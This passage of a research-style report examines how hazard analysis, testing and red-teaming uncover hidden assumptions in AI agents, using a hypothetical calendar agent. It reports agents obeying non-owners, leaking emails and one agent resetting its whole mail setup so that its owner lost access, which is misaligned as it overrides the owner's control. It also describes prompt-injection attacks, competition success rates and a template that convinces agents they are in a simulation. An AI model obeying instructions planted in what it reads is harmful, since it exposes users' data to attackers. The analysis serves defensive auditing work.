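Suokas and Pyy identified the factors that contributed to each incident, then judged which of these factors the methods would have identified if applied to the whole plant. A validity of 1 would mean that the methods would have identified every factor.

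| Part of the system | Validity |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 0.66 |
| People | 0.49 |
| Management and information | 0.33 |
| Overall | 0.55 |

The methods would have identified a little over half of what went wrong. The hardest factors to identify included maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process. In STPA's terms, an operator who misdiagnoses the process has a wrong process model.

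The overall figure could be too high or too low. Nobody had analysed the plants beforehand, and the evaluators knew what had happened. Hindsight probably made the methods look better, because someone who has just read about a closed valve can easily believe that a HAZOP team would have thought of one. But the plants had presumably already dealt with some of their more obvious hazards, so the remaining ones may have been harder than average to find.

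The differences between the rows are more informative than the overall figure, because most of the calendar agent's assumptions are about people and organisations, where these methods did worst. Suokas and Pyy also expected an analysis to cover management factors mostly in general terms. For example, a team might write "inadequate supervision" without noticing that, as at Uber, nobody watches the videos of test drivers.

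### One late signal in a cooling system

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, compared six methods on a system that pumps water into a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The analysts did not know what had gone wrong with the system. The six methods included HAZOP, FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis, which starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

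Steam from the reactor drives a turbine, which runs the pump. A controller regulates the turbine by adjusting a valve, but only after it receives an "enable" signal. At one plant, the switch that sent this signal responded too late, when the turbine had already sped up so much that it tripped (shut down automatically). No component had failed, but the designers had relied on the controller starting before the turbine gathered speed.

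*Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (Thomas, 2018) shows how this appeared in the STPA results. The unsafe control action was a command to open the valve further when the turbine was already spinning too fast. The analysis lists about a dozen possible causes of that action involving bad feedback, including an enable signal that arrives too late because somebody has misaligned the switch or set it too high.

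EPRI's team presented the work to an advisory committee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as transcribed in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013). Bruce Geddes of EPRI recalled that when Thomas showed his colleagues the list of causes, they stopped him and told him he had found the problem. Thomas had been working from conceptual design information, whereas the plant had discovered the problem when the event happened.

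*Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a presentation about STPA, also describes the trial as a blind study to see which method could identify the accident. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) repeats the account from the *STPA Primer*, a guide by Leveson and others, that only STPA found the scenario.

This is good evidence that STPA can lead an analyst to an unstated assumption without hindsight, but much weaker evidence of how often it does, because there was only one flaw to find. A method that finds only one in 20 such flaws would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in a single trial.

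The people who recognised the right entry already knew what had gone wrong. A designer reading the same list beforehand would have seen about a dozen possible causes, with nothing to single out the switch, and would have had to take them all seriously. To measure how useful such a list is, a trial would also have to record how many entries turned out not to matter.

Members of the committee had doubts too. John Stetkar pointed out that this was one system with fairly simple controls, and said designers of diesel generators had been bypassing this kind of control function for 50 years to prevent the same problem. If so, an engineer with the right experience could have caught the flaw without STPA. Stetkar also warned that people lose interest when they have to judge a long table row by row. Thomas agreed that a person has to make the judgements, but said STPA guides that person more than a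 fault tree does. He added that analysts could reduce this table to about seven rows.

EPRI didn't recommend using STPA alone. Dave Blanchard of its team told the committee that no single method clearly combined completeness with a reasonable amount of work. Among other combinations, the team suggested using a fault tree to identify dangerous plant-level behaviour, and then STPA to look for its causes in the digital controls.

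### Regulators look for flaws that others missed

The NRC later had its own staff try STPA on control systems whose original designers and reviewers had overlooked flaws, some of which had led to real events. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) describes the seminars and workshops, which 59 people attended, from summer hires to people with decades of experience. In one seminar exercise, participants individually analysed a real control system. In the workshops, random groups of two to eight people analysed two more. Nobody told participants that these flaws existed.

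Every group found real flaws, and teams of about four or more produced the most consistent results. These exercises improve on EPRI's trial because they covered more than one system and involved more analysts, who were new to the method.

However, they do not show that STPA works better than other methods. The organisers chose systems in which conventional analysis had already failed, so STPA could hardly do worse than the earlier teams. A fair comparison would also include flaws that conventional teams had caught, to see whether the STPA groups would have missed any. It would need parallel groups using another method as well, because a fresh group of regulators might have found some of the flaws with HAZOP or just by reading the design carefully.

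The groups could consult an expert facilitator about the method, and some participants specialised in operating experience and may have recognised an event. Thomas does not report what share of the known flaws each group found, or how many of its other findings were irrelevant. The NRC staff wrote that they did not yet understand well what affects the quality of an STPA analysis, and wanted to try the method on a real project before relying on it.

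### Checking against an existing analysis

Researchers can compare a new hazard analysis with an existing one instead of waiting for an accident. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, did this for a backup system at the Loviisa nuclear power plant in Finland. The system adds water to the spent fuel pool if normal cooling fails, and operators control it entirely by hand.

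The plant's existing risk model used two kinds of analysis. An FMEA covered 40 ways that 27 components could fail. A human reliability analysis, which examines how operators can make mistakes and how likely those mistakes are, had identified four errors. Koivisto could identify all 40 failures with STPA and found scenarios similar to the four errors. The STPA scenarios also described the operators' errors in more detail, including possible reasons for connecting the pump to an empty tank, such as following the wrong procedure.

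Even so, Koivisto concluded that STPA seemed to offer "little benefit compared to the added analysis time". It produced many scenarios with no way to rank them, and FMEA was probably more efficient for listing component failures. The experts Koivisto spoke to thought the control diagram was the most useful part, because it brought together information from many documents.

The match with the existing model is reassuring, but less so than a match in a blind test would be. Koivisto doesn't mention hiding the model from the analyst, and someone who knows the 40 failures can usually phrase an STPA scenario to include each one. The comparison also can't reveal assumptions missing from both analyses. STPA's supporters recommend it above all for software and complicated interactions, so its advantage should be smaller for a manually operated cooling system.

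Teikari describes earlier comparisons that favoured STPA more. At Canada's Darlington nuclear plant, an STPA of a shutdown system found more hazards and causes than an earlier FMEA, although none of the additions was particularly significant. For a Japanese cargo spacecraft, STPA covered every cause in the existing fault trees and added others, such as delayed commands and delayed feedback.

These results fit the *STPA Primer*'s claim that STPA identifies every cause that other techniques do. But Loviisa and Darlington give reason to question how useful the additional causes it finds are. In 2014 Teikari also noted that few people had applied STPA without direct involvement by Leveson or her students. Koivisto's study is useful partly because it comes from outside that group.

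### What 57 students overlooked

Studies that count only successes do not measure how much an analyst misses. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured those misses for STRIDE, which sorts security threats into six kinds, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. Over three years, 57 master's students in 14 teams applied STRIDE to an online publishing system for newspapers. They had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, which developed the method, and could use a catalogue of possible threats.

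The researchers decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system, then checked which of those each team had reported. In the third year, the students added some security controls to the system before analysing it.

| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 4 |
| Share of applicable threats found | 36% | 31% |
| Share of reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |

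The teams overlooked 64% to 69% of the threats on average, although most of what they reported was correct. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent more time on the task did not tend to find more threats. The students didn't find the method hard, and they seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

These figures may still overstate how well the teams did. The catalogue was the answer key, so missing a threat that wasn't in it didn't affect a team's score. The students had the catalogue in front of them, so many of their misses didn't come from failing to imagine a threat. Scandariato and colleagues thought the number of possible threats had overwhelmed the students. Professionals might do better, but a longer list of prompts won't necessarily help people who already have too many to work through.

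The study also provides some evidence that the analysis made students examine an assumption. Before the third-year teams used STRIDE, the researchers asked them to write requirements for authentication, which is how a system checks who somebody is. All four teams assumed that some form of authentication already existed. After the STRIDE analysis, they wrote about passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and ways for customers to check that they were dealing with the real publisher. With only four teams and no control group, some of the improvement could have come from looking at the system a second time, but the researchers did directly observe the teams beginning to question something they had taken for granted.

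### What researchers have measured for AI systems

Since 2025, most researchers who have used hazard analysis on AI systems, or used AI to carry it out, have not measured how much the analysis misses. In the studies described in the previous section, Hong and colleagues counted hazards, Raeisdanaei and colleagues had reviewers rate the entries a model wrote, and Senczyszyn and colleagues measured how a drone performed in wind.

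The test by Tetteh and colleagues came closest to having a hidden answer, because their models had to recover principles that the researchers had already written down. But the researchers had derived those principles with STPA too. If STPA tends to miss a certain kind of problem, the principles probably omit it as well.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a hypothetical deployment of an advanced AI system and concluded that the method can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. The study illustrates what STPA produces but can't measure how complete the analysis is, because a hypothetical deployment has no incidents to compare it with.

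A blind test on agents would be fairly easy to set up. Researchers could take the design documents of several agents that had caused incidents and remove anything written after the incidents happened. Teams would then list the hazards they found, some using STPA, some using another method, and some only reading the documents for the same number of hours. Judges who didn't know which team had written which list would count the incidents each list anticipated and the entries that matched no incident. If a language model did the analysis, the incidents would have to be more recent than its training data, which might otherwise include reports of them.

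### Never raised, dismissed, or left undone

When an accident happens after a hazard analysis, people may conclude that the analysts missed it. Baybutt (2003), in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*, lists more than a dozen reasons why analyses in the chemical industry fail to prevent accidents. They come down to three failures, which leave different traces:

| Failure | Calendar agent | What an auditor would find later |
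|---|---|---|
| Nobody raised the scenario | Nobody considers that an outsider can write to the calendar. | Nothing |
| The team raised it and dismissed it | Someone suggests a hostile invitation, and the others say that nobody would bother. | A note at best |
| The team recorded it, but nobody acted | The list recommends restricting the email tool, but the work never gets scheduled. | An open entry |

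Teams miss some scenarios because they lack the knowledge to think of them, or because the scenarios require several events in different parts of a plant. Baybutt also describes failures that have little to do with knowledge. After finding a serious problem, a team may feel it has finished with that part of the process and move on too early. A team may also copy its results from one production line to another that looks identical, although only one of them has a pressure relief device. A firm could make the same mistake with an agent by reusing one department's analysis in another where several people share a calendar.

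The team in the EPRI trial nearly dismissed a scenario that could happen. One row of the STPA table combined low turbine speed with a high flow of water. Geddes told the NRC committee that he had thought this was impossible until Thomas pointed out that valves leak and equipment breaks. A group with a less persistent analyst might have dropped the row. Baybutt observes that teams tend to reject scenarios that no member has experienced, and that a member who doesn't believe a scenario could happen may persuade the others to reject it. A long record of safe operation makes this more likely. Teams also dismiss scenarios as harmless. For example, operators who have often seen a temperature exceed its limit without consequences may stop treating it as a warning.

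If a scenario isn't dismissed during the discussion, the team still has to recommend a change, management has to agree to it, and someone has to carry it out. Better methods for finding hazards could not have helped at Bhopal, because auditors had already recorded most of the dangerous practices there.

Baybutt argues from professional experience and gives no counts, so we don't know which failure is most common. The studies described above don't show this either. Suokas and Pyy estimated only whether a method would have identified a factor. In the STRIDE study, a team may have left a threat out of its report because nobody thought of it or because the team considered it and wrongly ruled it out. None of these studies tracked who acted on the results.

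The three failures compound. Suppose that analysts raise 55% of the factors that later matter, which is Suokas and Pyy's overall figure. If the team keeps 80% of those and the firm acts on 80% of what the team keeps, then it addresses

0.55 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.35,

or about 35% of them. The two 80% figures are made up for illustration, but any losses at the later stages make the share of accidents prevented smaller than the share of hazards found. An agent team that keeps its rejected scenarios, with the reasons for rejecting them, will at least be able to tell after an incident where the process failed.

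### Estimating how much two teams have missed

Taylor (1981) argued in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. Taylor examined how complete a risk analysis was while engineers built and ran a chemical plant. Most teams want to know sooner how complete their analysis is, and a technique called capture–recapture can give them a rough estimate.

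Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch are marked, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake. To estimate the number of assumptions in a design, two teams search it separately. The assumptions that both teams list correspond to the marked fish in the second batch.

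Suppose one team finds 24 assumptions about an agent's environment and another finds 18, with nine in common. Half of the second team's assumptions are also on the first team's list, which suggests that the first team found about half of the total and that there are about 48. This simple calculation tends to give too high a figure when the numbers are small. A formula by the statistician Douglas Chapman corrects for that. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers the two teams found and m is the number in common, the estimated total is

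(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (25 × 19) / 10 − 1 = 46.5.

Between them the teams found 24 + 18 − 9 = 33 different assumptions, so about 13 or 14 are still missing.

With numbers this small, the estimate is imprecise even if everything else is right. Its standard error is about 7.6, so the total could plausibly be as high as 61, which would leave 28 to find.

Someone also has to decide which entries match. One team might write "Event titles contain nothing private" and the other "Everyone notified of a change may see the reason for it". These overlap, but a safeguard for one would not necessarily cover the other. If a lenient judge counted 12 matches instead of nine, the estimated total would fall to about 35.5. The teams would have found 30 different assumptions, so only five or six would seem to be missing.

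Shared blind spots are a more serious problem. The formula treats the two searches as independent, so that finding an assumption is no more likely for the second team because the first team found it. In reality, some assumptions are easy for almost anyone to notice and others are hard for everyone. Suppose there are really 80 assumptions, 16 easy and 64 hard. Each team finds most of the easy ones and few of the hard ones, and within each group the two teams search independently. On average, the results could then look like this:

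| | Number | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16 | 12 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Hard | 64 | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Total | 80 | 24 | 18 | 9 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 46.5, but this time 47 assumptions are missing instead of 13 or 14. Most of the overlap comes from the easy assumptions, which makes the lists look more complete than they are.

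In the extreme case, neither team can find an assumption. For example, if both start from a control diagram that omits people who send invitations, both will miss the assumptions about those people. The estimate would be the same whether there were one such assumption or 50. The STRIDE students show that this can happen, since all four of the third-year teams initially took authentication for granted. An experiment described in the next section also found that programmers who work separately tend to make some of the same mistakes.

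The estimate can also be too high if the teams look in different places. For example, if one considers only attackers and the other only accidents, their lists will barely overlap. Two teams from the same company, working from the same documents, are more likely to miss the same hazards. Recruiting one of the teams from the people who will use the agent would help.

For most pairs of teams, then, the estimate is safer to read as a minimum. An estimate of 13 or 14 missing assumptions is a good reason to keep looking. An estimate close to zero could mean the lists are nearly complete, or that both teams overlooked the same assumptions.

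## What do tests and red-teaming find, and which assumptions do they share?

Hazard analysts work from a description of an agent, whereas testers run the agent itself, so a test can reveal that the agent depends on an assumption that no document states and no designer held. In the driving simulator, for example, the car failed to brake for people crossing from left to right. But a test can reveal such an assumption only if it includes a situation in which the assumption is false and somebody recognises the result as a failure.

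### How a test repeats the design

The people who test an agent choose the users, the inputs and the criterion for success. They often built the agent themselves or have read the same documents as those who did. Suppose the calendar agent's developers fill a test calendar with meetings between colleagues, because that is what they picture, and script a user who reads the agent's question and answers it. A run passes if the calendar ends up without conflicts and every attendee has received one email. The agent could disclose a medical appointment in that email and still pass, because the criterion doesn't cover the content of the emails.

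A success criterion can contain an assumption even when the test inputs are realistic. τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks for agents, compares the database at the end of each conversation with a single expected state. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), people played the customers and then judged whether the agent had succeeded. They counted 70.6% of the conversations that failed the benchmark's check as successes, and 33% of those that passed as failures or only partial successes. Their judgments can also be wrong, since a customer can't see a wrong entry in the database. But the check assumes that each task has one right outcome, so it fails an agent that found another acceptable solution as well as one that mishandled the request.

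Testers also rely on the test environment to contain the agent, which has not always been true, as the next section describes.

### Twenty-seven programs and the same mistakes

One remedy is to have somebody else write the tests, which should work well if people who work separately make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that premise on programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

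The researchers were investigating N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Its promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that they had checked extensively.

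Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255, roughly ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. One concerned checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by calculating the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at one end. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers.

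Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification had caused the shared faults. The students' common background didn't explain them either, because the shared faults in the preliminary analysis all turned up at both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program with several of these faults. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers.

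Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend beyond this one small problem. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it fails. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of making inaccurate statements. For an audit, it is enough that separate people made the same mistakes far more often than chance would explain.

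The experiment studied programs, but someone who works out the correct answer for a test does much the same job as the programmer. If both forget the same case, the faulty program passes. Some engineers had proposed running two versions of a program on many inputs and accepting any answer on which they agreed, but this method can't detect a mistake that both versions share.

More tests can make up for some of this. The cosine fault caused at most 206 failures per million inputs in any program, so 200 random tests had at most about a 4% chance of catching it. A million tests did catch it, but they depended on a generator that could produce the awkward inputs and on a reliable reference program. For the calendar agent, no generator covers everything people write in calendars, and no reference agent always behaves correctly.

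Interest in comparing multiple versions of a program is returning now that language models have made programs easy to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Anyone who uses one model to check another's work needs to know how often the two make the same mistakes.

### Simulated users are too cooperative

Testing an agent that talks to people takes a lot of conversations, so developers often have a language model play the user. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 such simulated users with 451 people, using the same agent and the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time.

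The conversations suggest why. These are the figures for GPT-4o, one of the models that played the customer:

| Share of the customer's turns | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switch to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

A customer simulated by a model tends to give a full name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person may just ask for help with a return. People also got angry when the agent made mistakes, while the simulated customers politely suggested something else. The simulated customers resemble the cooperative user a designer is likely to have in mind, so testing with them will rarely show what happens when users are less cooperative.

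More capable models do not reliably simulate customers more realistically. The researchers also ran a small trial in which they instructed a model to imitate the human behaviour they had observed. Some features improved, but the model's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Averaging results across people can hide assumptions too. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria tried 18 of the benchmark's retail tasks with an older agent based on GPT-4o. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 people in this age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries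 were not statistically significant. Probably nobody designed the agent for speakers of one dialect, so interviews with the designers would not have revealed this dependence either.

The errors went in both directions. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, the rate with Americans was 39%. The first gap may be partly an artefact, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs, and tasks chosen for an extreme result tend to score closer to the average when repeated. That can't explain the second gap, because the agent's average with simulated users was well above 60%.

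Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and decided who was at fault. With simulated users, they blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of cases and the user alone in 40%. With people, they blamed the agent in 24.5% and the user in 62.2%. A developer who tests only with simulated users will therefore spend time on the agent's mistakes and see fewer of the misunderstandings that people introduce. An auditor should also be slow to accept user error as an explanation. If a return goes wrong because a customer forgot to mention one of two items, the design relied on customers mentioning everything.

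In both studies, people were paid to act out written instructions, and someone whose own parcel is missing may behave differently. Simulated users are still useful because they are cheap and a developer can repeat the same test after every change. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and level of difficulty.

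### What a red team's brief leaves out

An ordinary tester checks whether the agent does its job. A red team starts from a bad outcome and looks for any way to cause it, including through people and inputs the designers never considered. But someone has to write the red team's brief, deciding what to attack, what the team may do, how long it has and who takes part.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found 13 ways in which the instructions varied. Some exercises lasted 30 minutes and others two weeks. Some gave testers only a chat window, and others a working agent and its tools. One simply told people to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single area of risk.

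If the brief for testing the calendar agent gives the team only a chat window, they can't try hostile invitations. If it bars them from involving real employees, they can't learn whether people read the approval question. A one-afternoon test can't show that users stop paying attention after a month, and a team of security specialists may never think of an assistant who shares a manager's calendar. Each restriction may be sensible, but the people who write the brief often know the design well and can easily exclude the same things the designers did.

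Feffer and colleagues rewrote the instructions from five real exercises in 45 versions to measure the effect of wording. They gave these to an AI attacker, which generated 22,500 attacks on five language models. When the instructions included examples, 21.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. When the instructions defined harm, 15.1% succeeded, compared with 18.7% when they didn't. Attacks succeeded slightly more often when the instructions named a broad area of harm than when they named a specific one. On average, changing the area of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). The researchers concluded that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery".

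These effects are modest. The examples and definitions also came with the original five texts, so other differences between those texts may explain part of the results. The experiment counted successful attacks, so it doesn't directly show that different briefs lead to different hidden assumptions. That claim rests mostly on the reasoning that a team can't find a fault in an input it isn't allowed to touch.

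### From a successful attack back to the design

The calendar agent's designers might assume that invitations come from colleagues. In a hypothetical attack, a red-teamer uses an outside account to send an invitation with a command in its description, and the agent obeys by emailing the week's events to that account. Doshi and colleagues didn't test an invitation from an outsider.

This proves that the agent can leak the calendar, but "invitations come from colleagues" may not be the assumption that matters most. The team can find out by changing one thing at a time:

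| Change to the test | What it means if the calendar still leaks |
|---|---|
| A colleague sends the same invitation. | The design relies on what invitations say, whoever sends them. |
| The text asks the agent to write to a colleague who shouldn't see the events. | Blocking outside addresses would not be enough. |
| The user has to approve each email. | The design relies on the user to read the request and refuse it. |

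Suppose the invitation works just as well when it comes from a colleague. Accepting invitations only from the firm's own staff would then stop this attacker, but a colleague could still paste text from an outside newsletter into an event. The more basic assumption is that an event's text never contains commands.

The log then leads back to the broad permissions the designers gave the listing and email tools. The designers also in effect trusted the descriptions when they gave them to the model along with the user's request, though they may never have consciously decided to. A language model receives both as one stream of text. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) argue that such a model has no reliable way to tell instructions from data, which makes prompt injection a structural weakness rather than a bug that developers can fix. If they are right, developers whose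 agents read outsiders' text cannot safely assume either that the text will contain no instructions or that the model will ignore them.

A developer who looks only at the attack might block its wording, and the next attacker will use different words. Tracing the attack back to the assumption behind it lets the developer ask why the agent reads event descriptions at all, since it needs only times and attendees to find a conflict. Removing the descriptions would close this route, although outsiders could still write text in event titles.

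### Attacks by the thousand

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 people made attacks of this kind on agents based on 22 language models. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools, including one in which a medical assistant must not reveal another patient's records. They also wrote the forbidden outcomes and the criteria for success, and offered $171,800 in prizes. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, and every model broke its rules at least once in every scenario.

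Participants could attack through the chat or plant instructions in material that the agent would read. The direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and the planted ones in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Participants chose which attacks to try, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that developers had prepared these agents better for direct attacks by users than for planted instructions.

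A later competition tested only planted instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. In one of the 41 scenarios, a marketing email causes an assistant to mark an urgent message as read, so the user misses a deadline. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

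The participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Real attackers would usually know less, so the researchers regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this type. The rates don't cover attackers who adapt over several exchanges, because the rules excluded them.

Newer models may resist attacks better. When the researchers replayed a selection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The organisers have repeated the competition several times since, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A new three-week public challenge targets production agent systems. Testing a complete product can show whether its permissions and other safeguards compensate for a model that sometimes follows untrusted instructions.

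### Agents that met people who weren't their owners

Shapira and colleagues gave their testers much looser instructions. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants, and gave them email accounts, a chat server and nearly unrestricted use of their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them in any way they could think of.

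The agents did many things for people who weren't their owners. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the stranger, after being told the matter was urgent. Another refused to give someone a social security number that the researchers had planted in its owner's mail, but when that person asked for the whole email, the agent handed it over with the number still in it. The safeguard seems to have relied on people asking for sensitive information by name.

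In another case, a researcher who wasn't the owner emailed an agent a secret and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After some discussion, and with the researcher's approval, it reset its whole mail setup, which left it unable to use its owner's account. The email was still on the server. A competition with fixed targets would probably have missed this, because nobody had listed "the agent destroys its own mail access" as a target.

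The agents also resisted some attacks. For example, one refused to forge the sender of an email despite repeated attempts to persuade it, and another refused to alter stored messages.

The study shows that these failures can happen but doesn't estimate how often they do. The software was at an early stage, and the agents had broader permissions than a cautious firm would grant. Still, OpenClaw is presented as a personal assistant that people run on their own devices, which suggests one person giving orders to their own agent. Once the researchers connected the agents to shared chat and email, anyone could give orders, and the agents had no reliable way to tell whose orders to follow.

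### Many attacks, few assumptions

The later competition produced 8,648 successful attacks but revealed fewer hidden assumptions than that. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. They also found five groups of near-identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks that used one template to convince the agent it was in a simulation. That template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

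All the attacks broke the broad assumption that an agent won't obey instructions in the material it reads, but the strategies point to some narrower assumptions too. An attack that imitates the model's own reasoning works if the system relies on nobody else writing in that style. One that imitates an official notice works if the system relies on official-looking text being genuine. An engineer could check these narrower assumptions separately, and they may need different safeguards.

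Each scenario in the competition has a place where an outsider can write, such as a product review or a code comment, and an action that the agent shouldn't take. These are assumptions about a particular environment. But the organisers chose the places and actions beforehand, so participants could only confirm that they were dangerous. We learn much more from the competition about how often a known kind of assumption fails than about which assumptions a given design contains.

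*Agents of Chaos* has far fewer cases, but they also overlap. Shapira and colleagues trace four of its 11 main case studies to the agents' lack of a reliable account of whom they serve and what they owe everyone else.

A team could turn a list of successful attacks into a list of assumptions by grouping the attacks by the smallest design change that would stop them. If withholding event descriptions stops 60 attacks, the team has found one assumption about descriptions. Grouping also makes progress easier to judge. In the competition, successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate until the end because participants could keep reusing what worked, so the rate is a poor guide to how many assumptions remain. Even estimating that number by capture–recapture would require counting distinct assumptions rather than attacks.

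The replayed attacks also reveal shared weaknesses, as the million radar inputs did. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. There were only 44 such attacks, and participants may have adapted some from attacks that had already worked elsewhere. Still, a developer shouldn't expect a second model to catch every attack that works on the first.

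### Who should do the searching?

None of these studies had experts, members of the public, affected users and automated attackers test the same agent with the same instructions. Feffer and colleagues, for instance, kept the attacker's expertise fixed in their main experiment. The evidence on how these groups differ therefore comes from studies with different targets.

Public competitions attract many people, but a few of them produce most of the successful attacks. In the later competition, four people each wrote all the attacks in one of the five groups. A public contest may therefore be mainly useful for finding unusually skilled people whom a company wouldn't have known to hire. Prizes also encourage participants to repeat a successful attack, whereas an auditor would rather they tried new ones.

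The 20 researchers in *Agents of Chaos* caused fewer failures, but of more kinds, including some that began with a friendly request. It isn't clear whether this was due to their expertise, the two weeks they had or the open brief. As AI researchers, they may also share some assumptions about agents with the people who build them.

Affected users can reveal assumptions without attacking the agent. The participants who spoke African American Vernacular English exposed a weakness just by trying to return a purchase. But they weren't looking for faults, and each saw only a few conversations, so it took researchers with records of many conversations to notice the pattern. A manager's assistant would probably discover within a day that the calendar agent asks the wrong person for approval.

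Automated attackers can easily try thousands of variations, and stronger models make better attackers. But they usually need a predefined target. The attacker in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) requires a malicious goal and a program that checks whether it has achieved that goal. It then looks for ways to achieve it by planting text in users' requests, tool descriptions and the environment. This could uncover an unexpected way to leak a calendar, but not a type of harm that nobody had specified.

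Combining manual and automated attacks makes sense for now, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this combination as the best current practice. In an audit for hidden assumptions, people who are free to choose what to test could look for new kinds of failure, and an automated attacker could then test how widely each one extends.

### Does red-teaming cover anything in particular?

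Critics object that red-teaming has no defined scope. If a company announces that a red team spent two weeks on its agent but doesn't say what the team tried, readers can't tell what a lack of findings means. Feffer and colleagues argue that success rates are impossible to interpret without the instructions behind them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities and that red-teaming is particularly hard when several agents interact.

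Defenders reply that coverage was never the aim. Shapira and colleagues point out that a single counterexample can show that a system is vulnerable, while showing that it is robust takes extensive evidence. They also see an open search as a good way to find problems that nobody knew to look for. A fixed scope would hinder this, because someone would have to list the problems first.

The reply is convincing for attacks that succeed. If the agent leaks a calendar, the claim that it can't is false, however haphazard the search was. But the reply offers little help to a developer who has to decide whether to release the agent after a red team has found nothing. That developer needs to know where the team looked.

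Publishing the brief would answer part of the objection without restricting the search. If the exact wording could help attackers, Feffer and colleagues suggest a general description that covers details such as how long the exercise lasted and what the testers could access. The team could also log what it tried, including failed attacks, as Shapira and colleagues did for some of theirs. Anything the brief ruled out can then go into the assumption registry as unchecked. For example, if the calendar agent's red team had only a chat window, the entry about invitations should be marked untested.

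## What do incident records of AI agents reveal, and what do they leave out?

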